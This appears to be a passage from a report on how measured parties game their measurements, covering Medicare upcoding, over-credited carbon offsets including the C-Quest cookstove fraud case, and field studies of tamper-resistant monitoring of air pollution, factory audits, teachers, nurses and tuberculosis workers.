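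Changing the formula has worked better. In UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. CMS phased in a new formula, V28, from 2024 to 2026. It dropped several diagnoses that plans and traditional Medicare recorded differently, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the extra coding by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. The excess left after the 5.9% cut had peaked at about 10% in 2022 and 2023. The money that plans receive for extra benefits reached a record high in 2026, so the change did not force an overall cut in benefits.

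The improvement may not last. MedPAC warns that insurers may adapt to V28, and Fiedler observes in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* (2026) that the coding gap has tended to grow when policy didn't change. Insurers can learn which of the remaining diagnoses raise their payments most. Leaving a condition out of the payment model also has a drawback, because plans then get no extra money for members who really have it.

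Audits compare submitted diagnoses with patients' medical records, so they can catch diagnoses that the records do not support. But an auditor would approve a true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to enter, and the plan would still receive too much for it.

In early 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews. In a chart review, an insurer searches a member's medical records for diagnoses that doctors didn't report. An unlinked review isn't tied to a specific visit. Fiedler cites an estimate that these reviews had raised average risk scores by 1.8% as of 2021. The savings would depend on how many of the diagnoses insurers can recover in other ways, such as having a doctor record them at the member's next appointment. Fiedler thinks CMS's forecast assumes insurers will recover only a small fraction.

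## Why did carbon offset monitoring overstate emission cuts?

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. Companies and countries buy credits to offset their own emissions. As with payments for saving electricity, the number of credits depends on a baseline that nobody can measure.

Monitoring overstated the cuts mainly because the developers who earned the credits could influence the baseline or choose generous assumptions. Some chemical plants made more waste gas and then earned credits for destroying it. Cookstove projects relied on surveys that probably exaggerated how often people used their new stoves. One large sample of these projects received an estimated nine times as many credits as it should have. Most of these cases have not been proven to be fraud. The clearest exception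 is C-Quest Capital, an American company whose former chief operating officer pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2024.

### How a credit is calculated

In its simplest form, the calculation is

credits = baseline emissions − measured emissions

Suppose a village's cooking fires would have emitted 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, but they emit 600 after a project hands out better stoves. The project earns 400 credits. The measured party is the developer, the company that runs the project and sells the credits, and the payer is whoever buys them.

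A registry, such as the non-profit Verra, sets the rules and issues the credits. The developer collects the data, and an outside auditor checks it. But the developer hires the auditor, as Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya point out in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, so a strict auditor risks losing the client.

Excess credits can raise emissions as well as waste money. If a factory buys those 400 credits instead of cutting 400 tonnes itself, but the stoves saved only 100 tonnes, emissions are 300 tonnes higher than if the factory had made the cut.

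### Paid to destroy waste

Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). Plants generally vent HFC-23 unless a rule or payment gives them a reason not to. Two United Nations schemes let them earn credits by burning it instead.

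Destroying HFC-23 was very profitable. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008. Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned roughly 12,000 credits, so the profit was at least €276,000 per tonne at the peak price and would still have been at least €48,000 at €5 a credit.

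A formula for a proposed Russian project, published by GEC, a Japanese environmental foundation, shows what the plant had to do to earn this. In simplified form,

credits = (gas destroyed − gas the plant would have destroyed anyway) × warming potential − the project's own emissions

Russian law did not require plants to destroy HFC-23, so the second term was zero and nearly every tonne fed into the incinerator earned credits. The formula treats all of that gas as if the plant would otherwise have made and vented it.

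Suppose a plant that normally produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year runs its process less carefully, produces 300 tonnes and burns all of it. The incinerator's meter correctly records 300 tonnes. At €10 a credit, the extra 100 tonnes bring in €12 million and cost at most €1.2 million to destroy. The plant would not have produced those 100 tonnes without the credits, so burning them did not reduce emissions, but the credits let their buyers emit another 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is baseline inflation, as when the Maine paper mills turned down their generators, except that the plant can do it every day.

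Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, looked for this pattern in data from projects registered under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let industrialised countries use credits from projects in developing countries. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Demand for refrigerant could affect output too, but it would not normally follow the dates on which credits were available. Schneider concluded that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real, and proposed a much stricter benchmark for the baseline.

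### Caps, and four plants without them

The CDM limited the problem by capping the amount of waste gas that could earn credits, based on the plant's production in earlier years. With a cap of 200 tonnes, the plant in the example would gain nothing by producing 300. But a plant that needed to produce only 150 tonnes would still gain by producing 200, and the cap rewards a plant for having produced more in those earlier years.

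Russian plants show what could happen without such limits. They earned credits through the other scheme, Joint Implementation, which let one industrialised country sell its emission cuts to another. The selling country usually approved the projects and issued the credits itself, and 97% of the scheme's credits had no international oversight. Yeo reports that Anja Kollmuss and a colleague studied four Russian plants that burned HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas. They found that three of the plants had lost their safeguards against extra waste and the fourth had never had any.

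All four plants generated more waste gas once they could earn credits for it. At one plant, the rate of waste SF6 production rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%, enough to earn more than eight times as many credits from the same output. Together, the plants received 54 million credits. The timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely, but the plants were following the rules that applied to them, and the findings do not prove fraud.

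The owner of one SF6 project, HaloPolymer Perm (2011), wrote that the project's only income came from selling credits. This supports its claim that it would not have burned the gas without the scheme, but it also means that the project's income depended entirely on how much gas there was to burn. The project counted each tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company was the auditor's client, according to Bureau Veritas Certification's *Determination of the SF6 destruction at JSC "HaloPolymer Perm"* (2011), but that is not evidence that the audit was wrong.

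Russia also had little reason to object to excess credits. A country that sells a credit cannot count that cut towards its own target, so selling false credits makes a demanding target harder to meet. But Russia could easily meet its target anyway, because its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a parallel study, Kollmuss and her colleague had serious doubts about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, which was in a similar position, but rated 97% of Germany's as sound. They estimated that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes, mostly because of projects other than these four plants.

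### Did the errors cancel out?

Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American think tank, reached a more favourable conclusion about the capped CDM plants. Carbon Pulse reports that they compared the credits issued to 12 HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 with their own estimates of the plants' emission cuts. Some projects received too many credits and others too few, but the errors nearly cancelled out.

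A cap can lead to too few credits, even in such a profitable business. Suppose two plants can each earn credits for at most 200 tonnes of waste. One would have produced 150 tonnes without the scheme but raises this to 200, so it earns credits for 50 tonnes of extra waste. The other has growing sales and would have produced 250 tonnes anyway. It burns all 250 but earns credits for only 200. Together they receive credits for 400 tonnes, which is also the amount they prevented from reaching the air.

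The second plant burns its last 50 tonnes without being paid for them because the first 200 are so profitable. The researchers acknowledged that this might not happen in projects where cutting emissions costs more. Their result also depends on an estimate of how much refrigerant the plants would have made without credits, the same baseline that can't be measured. Several of the over-credited projects had raised production in 2001–2004, the years the CDM used to set the caps, but rising demand could also explain that.

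The study doesn't contradict Schneider, since a plant could have made waste to earn credits even if the total was about right. It suggests that a strict cap can protect the climate when nobody can stop individual plants from gaming the system. The European Union and New Zealand nevertheless banned these credits from their emissions trading schemes.

### Cookstoves credited nine times over

About 2.4 billion people cook over smoky fuels or kerosene. A more efficient stove burns less wood or charcoal for the same meal, and other projects switch households to a cleaner fuel. The developer has to estimate the effect in thousands of separate kitchens. Roughly,

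credits = stoves in use × fuel saved per stove × emissions per tonne of fuel

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 cookstove projects in 25 countries. These projects accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the methods the team studied. Wherever a developer had relied on a survey or a questionable standard value, the team used figures from independent research instead. To get a margin of error, they repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible range.

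The projects had received 26.7 million credits for an estimated 2.9 million tonnes of real cuts, or 9.2 times too many. The margin of error runs from 7.0 to 11.5. No single mistake was anywhere near that large, but the errors multiply. The projects' own surveys differed sharply from the independent studies on how people cooked:

| | Projects' surveys | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves still in use | 86% | 58% |
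| Meals cooked on the new stove, where it is in use | 98% | 52% |
| Meals for which the household also used the old stove | 2% | 68% |

Suppose a developer hands out 1,000 stoves, each of which would save two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if a family used it for every meal. The survey figures in the first two rows give a yearly saving of 1,000 × 0.86 × 0.98 × 2 = 1,686 tonnes. The independent figures give 603 tonnes, so these two differences alone nearly triple the credits.

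The largest single source of error was the assumed share of wood that does not grow back. When new trees replace the wood people burn, they absorb the carbon dioxide again, so a project should earn credits only for wood that is not replaced. If the true share in the example is 40% and the developer assumes 80%, the credits double again, and the project receives 1,348 instead of 241. The sampled projects assumed shares that were on average three times as high as the best published estimates. Correcting this alone would have reduced the sample's credits by a factor of 1.7. That factor is below three partly because big projects count for more in the total.

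Charcoal projects made a similar mistake in estimating how much wood goes into a tonne of charcoal. The standard value was six tonnes, which a UN panel reduced to four in 2022. The higher value inflated credits by a factor of 1.5. Errors in how many stoves were in use, how often people used them and how much fuel they burned each inflated credits by a further factor of about 1.4.

One error instead understated the savings from cookstoves. An early agreement barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its cookstove methods calculated savings as if families would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. Across the sample, correcting the emission values alone would have raised the number of credits.

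The 9.2 figure is an estimate. The researchers did not visit the 51 projects, and the independent studies disagree widely. The share of meals cooked on the new stove, for example, ranges from 16% to 85%. If the sampled projects ran unusually well, they deserved more credits than the researchers estimated. But the lower end of the margin of error is seven, so the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the original credits to be reasonable.

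### Cooking for the visitors

The surveys were unreliable even when everyone answered in good faith. Under one common method, the developer's staff ask whether the household used the new stove in the past week or month. The method counts a "yes" as constant use for the next year or two, with a deduction if the household says it also uses the old stove. People tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite evidence that this can double reported stove use.

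A better method is the kitchen performance test, in which project staff weigh a household's fuel over several days. The test doesn't rely on the family's memory, and it includes fuel burned in the old stove. But the family knows it is being watched, which may change how it cooks.

Simons and co-authors used hidden sensors to test whether households change their stove use when observers are present. Households used the new stove more and the old one less while being observed. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues use this experiment to set the limits of their correction for these tests, which allows for up to 53% less use of the new stove and up to 29% more use of the old one when observers are absent. At the 53% limit, a family that cooked ten meals on the new stove during a test week would cook about five on it in a normal week.

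The scale in such a test is accurate, and the family may only be trying to please a guest. Careful drivers in the car insurance studies could earn a discount, but this bias can appear even when the people being observed get no reward, and the developer still gains from it.

### Error, favourable choices and fraud

Most of the over-crediting came from methods that the registries allowed. A developer who used an official value for charcoal was following the rules, and a low-quality survey can produce wrong results even if no one tampers with it.

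Better estimates of how much harvested wood does not grow back had been public for eight years, yet every project in the sample used a higher value. Some developers kept records of fuel sales, which would have shown how much people used their stoves, but left them out of the calculation. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues take this as evidence of the developers' incentives. Choosing a method because it gives more credits is gaming under this report's definition, even when the rules permit it. But an individual developer may have chosen the official value because it was easy and the auditor would accept it, and the totals don't show which motive applied.

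Projects that metered fuel or recorded its sale were over-credited much less, receiving 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. But this figure is based on only three projects, all of which supplied wood pellets, and its margin of error (0.6 to 2.4) includes 1, which would mean accurate crediting. The researchers also accepted the metered data as correct, so their method could not have detected a faulty or manipulated meter. The comparison is good evidence against surveys but provides little evidence about how well meters resist tampering.

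Calyx Global, a company that rates carbon credits, agrees in *The Cookstove Debate* (2024) that metering is the most accurate method, but considers it currently unsuitable for most rural project areas because they are remote and lack people to maintain the equipment. It also objects to the recommendation that carbon markets pay only for the cleanest stoves, such as electric or gas stoves. Families who gather firewood for free may be unable to afford the fuel, so the rule could exclude the poorest.

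Those objections to the proposed remedies are serious, but they don't justify excess credits. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues also suggest that a project without meters could use cautious values from published research at no cost. An improved wood stove could still earn credits, though far fewer. The main difficulty is that the smaller payment might not cover the cost of reaching remote households.

### The survey results at C-Quest Capital

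C-Quest Capital was one of the world's largest cookstove developers. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud. The allegations in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* go well beyond optimistic assumptions.

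In August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia indicated that the stoves saved about half as much as the company had expected. Newcombe allegedly called this "a disaster for us", and Goswami wrote that the only option left was to "'revise' the survey results". According to the indictment, they and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, then had someone outside the company fill out false survey forms to match the new numbers.

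Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt missing and broken stoves in the survey samples and reported them as working. In a civil case, the US commodities regulator's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (CFTC, 2024) alleges that staff reported such stoves as having worked for the whole period and sometimes left out bad results.

Repairing stoves during a survey can be very profitable because the results from a small sample determine the credits for the whole project. Suppose a developer has installed 100,000 stoves and 30% of them are broken. Surveyors visit 100 homes and find 70 working stoves, so the project should get credits for 70,000. If they fix the other 30 and report that all 100 work, it gets credits for 100,000. Those 30 repairs earn the project credits for 30,000 more stoves, nearly all of which are still broken. An auditor who visited the same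 homes afterwards would find every stove working.

Newcombe stepped down in February 2024. The problem became public in June, when C-Quest announced that it had found wrongdoing by him and had informed the authorities, according to OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*. Verra, the registry that had issued the credits, suspended 27 projects. Newcombe had sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023.

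Newcombe denies the charges. His spokesperson said the accusations were part of a scheme by an investor, Vision Ridge, to force him to give up his majority stake in C-Quest. Newcombe's successor as chief executive had been a partner at Vision Ridge. The Washington Post reported that, according to the spokesperson, Newcombe pushed for more reliable surveys. Anonymous sources at the company told the newspaper that he and others had first identified the excess credits.

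By October 2024, Verra had finished reviewing 22 projects and cancelled 5,004,915 credits, nearly a third of the 15.8 million it had issued to them. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the excess credits. Verra did not explain how it had calculated the correct number of credits, as reddmonitor complained in *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation*.

By Verra's figures, C-Quest had received about 1.5 times as many credits as it should have, far below the 9.2 times that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found in their sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Verra looked for credits beyond what its rules allowed, while the researchers also questioned the rules. If Verra kept its usual assumptions about forests and stove use, the credits that survived its review may still overstate the real cuts, even if the project data were honest.

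Steele has pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges, so his own part is proven, and he is cooperating with prosecutors. Prosecutors decided not to charge C-Quest because it had reported itself, cooperated and agreed to cancel credits. C-Quest agreed to pay the commodities regulator a $1 million penalty, according to Mondaq's *CFTC, DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud*.

The charges against Newcombe and Goswami remain allegations. A judge postponed their trial in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the judge refused a government request to speed up the case, and Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025) reported another delay. Climate Litigation Database's *United States v.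 Newcombe* lists the indictment but no verdict.

### Stoves with SIM cards

If a stove records its own use, no one has to ask the family or send an observer. In 2026 the registry Gold Standard approved the first 1,600 credits from a project in Bangladesh that uses such stoves, according to Changemakr's *Cookstoves with SIM cards are reviving a contested carbon credit*. Each stove, made by ATEC, has a SIM card that sends usage data to an outside verifier. The developer doesn't have to choose a sample of homes, so repairing a few stoves before a survey would no longer inflate the results.

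Running a stove just to earn credits is unlikely to be profitable at recent prices. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate that even the best-performing pellet projects save about 0.007 tonnes of carbon dioxide per stove per day. At $4 a credit, roughly the price of African cookstove credits in late 2024, a day's savings would earn less than three cents, which would hardly cover the fuel. Altering the transmitted data could be much cheaper, so the verifier still has to check that the readings come from real stoves in real homes.

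The meter also records only the new stove's energy use. Gold Standard's method uses that figure to estimate how much fuel the household would have burned to do the same cooking on its old stove. This is reasonable if the new stove replaces the old one. But suppose a family still cooks three meals a day over a wood fire and uses the new stove to make extra tea. The meter correctly records the energy used to make the tea, and the project earns credits for the wood it would have taken to boil the water, although the family burns as much wood as before.

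Households often cook more when they get a second burner. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues reduced the estimated savings by 22% to allow for this in projects that had not weighed the household's fuel. A temperature sensor of the kind researchers already use could show whether the family still lights the old stove. It would not measure how much of the wood grows back, so the developer would still need an independent estimate of forest regrowth.

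## What happens when the measured party loses control of the measurement?

Cookstove developers ran their own surveys, and hospitals wrote the records that set their penalties. Governments and charities have sometimes taken away this control over measurement by installing automatic sensors, assigning auditors or handing out cameras with sealed clocks. Researchers have studied several of these changes with randomised trials or similarly strong comparisons, so the evidence is better than for most of the cases above.

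When the measured party loses control of the measurement, reporting or behavior usually improves a lot. Reported air pollution in China rose by 35% when automatic monitors took over, false audit reports in the Indian state of Gujarat fell by about 80%, and teacher absence in a group of rural schools halved. But a similar attendance scheme for nurses stopped working within 18 months, apparently because their supervisors let them claim more and more excused absences. In some of these cases people risked a fine or their career instead of a payment, but they had the same reason to make the reading look better.

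### Automatic air monitors in China

China's central government judges local environmental officials partly on air pollution readings, and it used to rely on local governments to report them. Around 2014 it switched cities to automatic stations, which send their data to a national centre every hour. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

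Suppose a city reports about 80 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre throughout May. Its automatic stations start on 1 June, and it then reports 108. Traffic and factories don't change that much overnight, so the air was probably just as dirty in May and the reports were probably too low. A dust storm on 1 June could also explain the jump in one city, but such coincidences should average out across many cities that switched on different dates.

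New instruments might also read higher than old ones even if nobody cheated. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes an estimated increase in more than 70% of the cities, whereas a purely technical difference should appear in nearly all of them. But random variation could hide such a difference in some cities, so 35% is an imperfect measure of deliberate under-reporting.

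Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the earlier figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

### Cotton in the air samplers

The jump reveals only the manipulation that automation stopped. Some officials went on to interfere with the automatic stations.

One of these stations stood in Chang'an district, in the city of Xi'an. The environment ministry had hired an outside company to maintain it and forbade unauthorised entry. In February 2016 district officials helped move the station to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, was among them and used the move to get hold of the key and memorise the password, according to InforMEA's summary of the court case, *Guiding Case No. 104*. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution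 Readings* (2018) reports that Li and three subordinates tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March, stuffing cotton padding into the samplers. Investigators found ten cotton face masks in Li's office, five of them cut into pieces.

The cotton is hard to classify, like the cake pan on the Colorado rain gauge. It obstructed the device, but the sensor correctly measured the air that reached it, which the cotton had cleaned.

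The national centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. That evening, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. The next afternoon it more than doubled within an hour while the nearby readings hardly changed, as would be expected if someone had removed the cotton. In June 2017 a court sentenced five people from Chang'an and two from another district of Xi'an to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

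He Limin, who ran the district's environmental bureau, had ordered staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". He told the court he was under immense pressure because performance reviews depended heavily on those readings (Caixin, *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings*, 2017).

The prison sentences did not stop a larger scheme in Linfen, in Shanxi province. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, people there tampered with six automatic stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. The national centre again spotted abnormal data, but only after almost a year. Detection may have taken longer partly because investigators had fewer genuine readings nearby for comparison with six stations altered.

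Officials can also clean the air around a station without touching the station itself, which takes no key or password. Local media reported that the environmental authority in Hanzhong sprayed water near its monitors to keep the dust down. In January 2018 the ministry complained that mist cannons, which spray a fine mist to remove dust, had interfered with monitoring. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) notes that the ministry didn't specify when this happened or how much it changed the data. Spraying only around a monitor is staging, because the air at the station really is cleaner but people a few streets away breathe as much dust as before.

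Nobody knows how common such interference is. It evidently did not cancel out the effect of automation, since Greenstone and colleagues found that the increase in reported pollution lasted.

### Cleaner air on measuring days

An accurate monitor can still produce a misleading average if people know when it is running. In the United States, many air monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory. A 1993 estimate put the cost of running one at about $41,000 a year for daily measurements and $21,000 for measurements every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore lets many sites measure every sixth day, and at the end of each year it publishes the next year's measuring days.

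The EPA uses the readings to decide whether each county meets national limits. In a county that fails, factories face more inspections and larger fines, and the federal government can hold back money for roads.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to track pollution on the other five days, when the monitors were off. The satellite passes over every site whether or not the monitor is on, and it estimates fine particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. A six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, so commuting and weekend patterns cancel out, and little besides the monitoring schedule would make pollution dip every sixth day.

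From 2001 to 2013, the air around these sites held 1.6% less particle pollution on measuring days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit and was almost zero when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor closed.

Suppose a county's air contains 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on ordinary days, and 7% less on measuring days. The monitor records an average of 14.4, so the county meets the limit of 15 that applied at the time, although its true average over all days is 15.3. The EPA averages readings over three years, and a real county would gain less over that period because the gap was this large only when the county was at risk of exceeding the limit.

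Local governments probably helped to create the gap. They sometimes issue air quality warnings and ask residents to drive less or avoid other polluting activities. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, these warnings were 10% more likely on measuring days. A warning does some good that day, but timing warnings to the EPA's calendar improves the readings more than the air people breathe over the year. Large gaps were also more common where many factories made wood products. Factories in that industry often run below capacity, which may make it easier for them to cut back for a day. However, the satellite data don't identify who cut back, and the satellite passes only once a day, around 10:30 a.m.

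Monitors also sometimes miss days when they should be running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. If operators switched monitors off on purpose, this was selective counting, but equipment that fails more often on polluted days could produce the same pattern.

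Measuring every day would remove the opportunity that Zou found and would cost about $12 million more a year for the roughly 600 sites on the one-in-six-day schedule. Measuring on secret random dates would remove most of it, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of random dates.

### Auditors the factory can't choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as carbon offset developers do. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

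Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
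- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the audits matched these re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. The auditors had reported particle emissions from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the colleges found them above it at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low number. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

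The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many auditing firms worked under both systems in the same season, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives, not from a better choice of firms.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group widened the gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

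The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as punishment. Truthful audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

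The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could collect both the fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution under the new system rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began and did not rise in the comparison group, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so something else could have changed at the same time.

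A factory could still stage a low reading under the new system, because it knew the audit date in advance and could switch on its filters or run its boiler at a lower load that day. If a re-check then found higher emissions, an auditor who had honestly recorded the low reading would seem to have under-reported and could lose part of the fee.

### Cameras for teachers

The charity Seva Mandir runs small schools in remote villages of Rajasthan. Each school has only one teacher, so it closes when the teacher is absent. In August 2003, visitors found 44% of the teachers absent.

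*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes what happened when the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly selected schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. Heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons that set the clock. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

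Teachers with cameras earned 1,000 rupees a month for 20 days of work. They gained 50 rupees for each extra day and lost 50 for each day short of 20, but never earned less than 500. A teacher who worked 15 days earned 750. In the 56 comparison schools, teachers earned 1,000 rupees a month however often they came.

To compare the two groups, the researchers sent someone to every school once a month without warning, rather than relying on the photographs. These visits did not affect anyone's pay. Over 30 months, the absence rate was 21% in schools with cameras and 42% in the others. If many teachers had taken the morning photograph, gone home and returned for the afternoon one, the visitors would have found their schools closed.

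When the school was open, visitors found the teachers teaching just as often as the comparison teachers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would have allowed them to come to school more but teach less while they were there. After a year, pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The charity found no sign that anyone had tampered with a camera's clock.

### Excused absences for nurses

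*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a similar scheme that Seva Mandir later tried with government nurses in the same part of Rajasthan. Nurses had to stamp a register on the clinic wall three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. The machine sat in a locked case, and a password protected its settings. Nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and those who did so in a second month would face suspension.

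In clinics with one nurse, the charity monitored Mondays, when all nurses were supposed to be in. It chose 33 clinics at random to get the machines and kept 39 for comparison. On unannounced Monday visits from May to October 2006, staff found 59% of the monitored nurses at work, compared with 30% of the others. From November to the following June, they found 43% at work in both groups.

As nurses stopped coming, the official records showed more "exempt days", which counted as attendance, rather than more absences. A nurse could claim an exempt day for a meeting or other official work away from the clinic, and her supervisor was supposed to check the claim. Suppose a nurse misses three of four Mondays. Her absence rate is 75%, so she loses three days' pay. If her supervisor accepts that she spent two of the missed Mondays on a vaccination survey, her recorded absence rate falls to 25% and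 she loses nothing.

The number of official meetings had not increased. The growth in exempt days came from claimed fieldwork, which is nearly impossible to verify. Banerjee and colleagues could not tell whether supervisors were excusing the nurses or the nurses were inventing the exemptions, because the officials would not share their lists of exempt days. The supervisors could have stopped the practice in either case, but they did not.

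Nurses also reported more "machine problems". A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she met someone from the charity to get it fixed, so she could avoid monitoring by putting off that meeting. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. In September 2007 the charity began requiring nurses to bring in broken machines themselves and collect them within three days. The charity couldn't make a similar rule for exemptions, because the government decided those.

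### Who decides what counts

The instruments in all three cases mostly recorded correctly what reached them. People in Xi'an altered the air going into the sampler, those near the American monitoring sites reduced pollution on the days when it was measured, and those running the clinics excused absences that would have reduced a nurse's pay.

The two attendance schemes are useful to compare because the same charity, Seva Mandir, ran both with similar devices. It employed the teachers, so it could check their photographs and calculate their pay itself. With the nurses, it could only pass the attendance data to local health officials, who decided which absences counted and whether to cut anyone's salary. The officials also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Exempting a nurse was easier for them than punishing her or openly cancelling a scheme the head of the district had wanted.

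The groups also differed in other ways, which weakens this comparison. The teachers were on short contracts that the charity could decline to renew, while the regular nurses had permanent government jobs. Some clinics had a second nurse on a yearly contract. The scheme's effect seemed to last longer for these nurses, but it had also disappeared by the end.

Giving someone discretion over an incentive scheme matters less than whether that person wants the scheme to work. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have "any discretion" over how to apply them, but this goes further than the evidence. Seva Mandir also used discretion when it credited teachers for days when a camera was broken, and their attendance stayed high.

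An independent record also depends on somebody acting on it. National officials received Xi'an's readings and investigated. They had no stake in making one district look clean. Seva Mandir sent the chief medical officer of its own district graphs of the growing number of exempt days, but the exemptions continued.

### Fingerprints in tuberculosis clinics

People are less likely to undermine a device that makes their work easier. Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in poor urban areas of India, pays its health workers a salary of about 5,600 rupees a month plus a bonus based on how many new patients they find. Patients need six months of pills, and a worker is supposed to watch them take each dose. Workers used to record patients and doses on paper, which let them earn more by inventing patients and look better by hiding those who stopped treatment.

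*Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2019) reports a randomised trial of fingerprint readers. Patients and workers scanned their fingers at each visit. A tablet sent the data to Delhi every day and alerted the worker when a patient missed a dose. The charity installed the readers in 34 of 65 areas. Over 12 to 14 months, the researchers compared the charity's records and the government's registers with their own surveys and unannounced visits.

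J-PAL's *On Track* (2020) reports that 5.5% of patients interrupted treatment in areas with fingerprint readers, compared with 7.3% elsewhere, a reduction of about 25%. Workers came to the clinic more often and made more home visits to patients who had missed doses. Cure rates did not differ, perhaps because so few patients interrupted treatment in either group.

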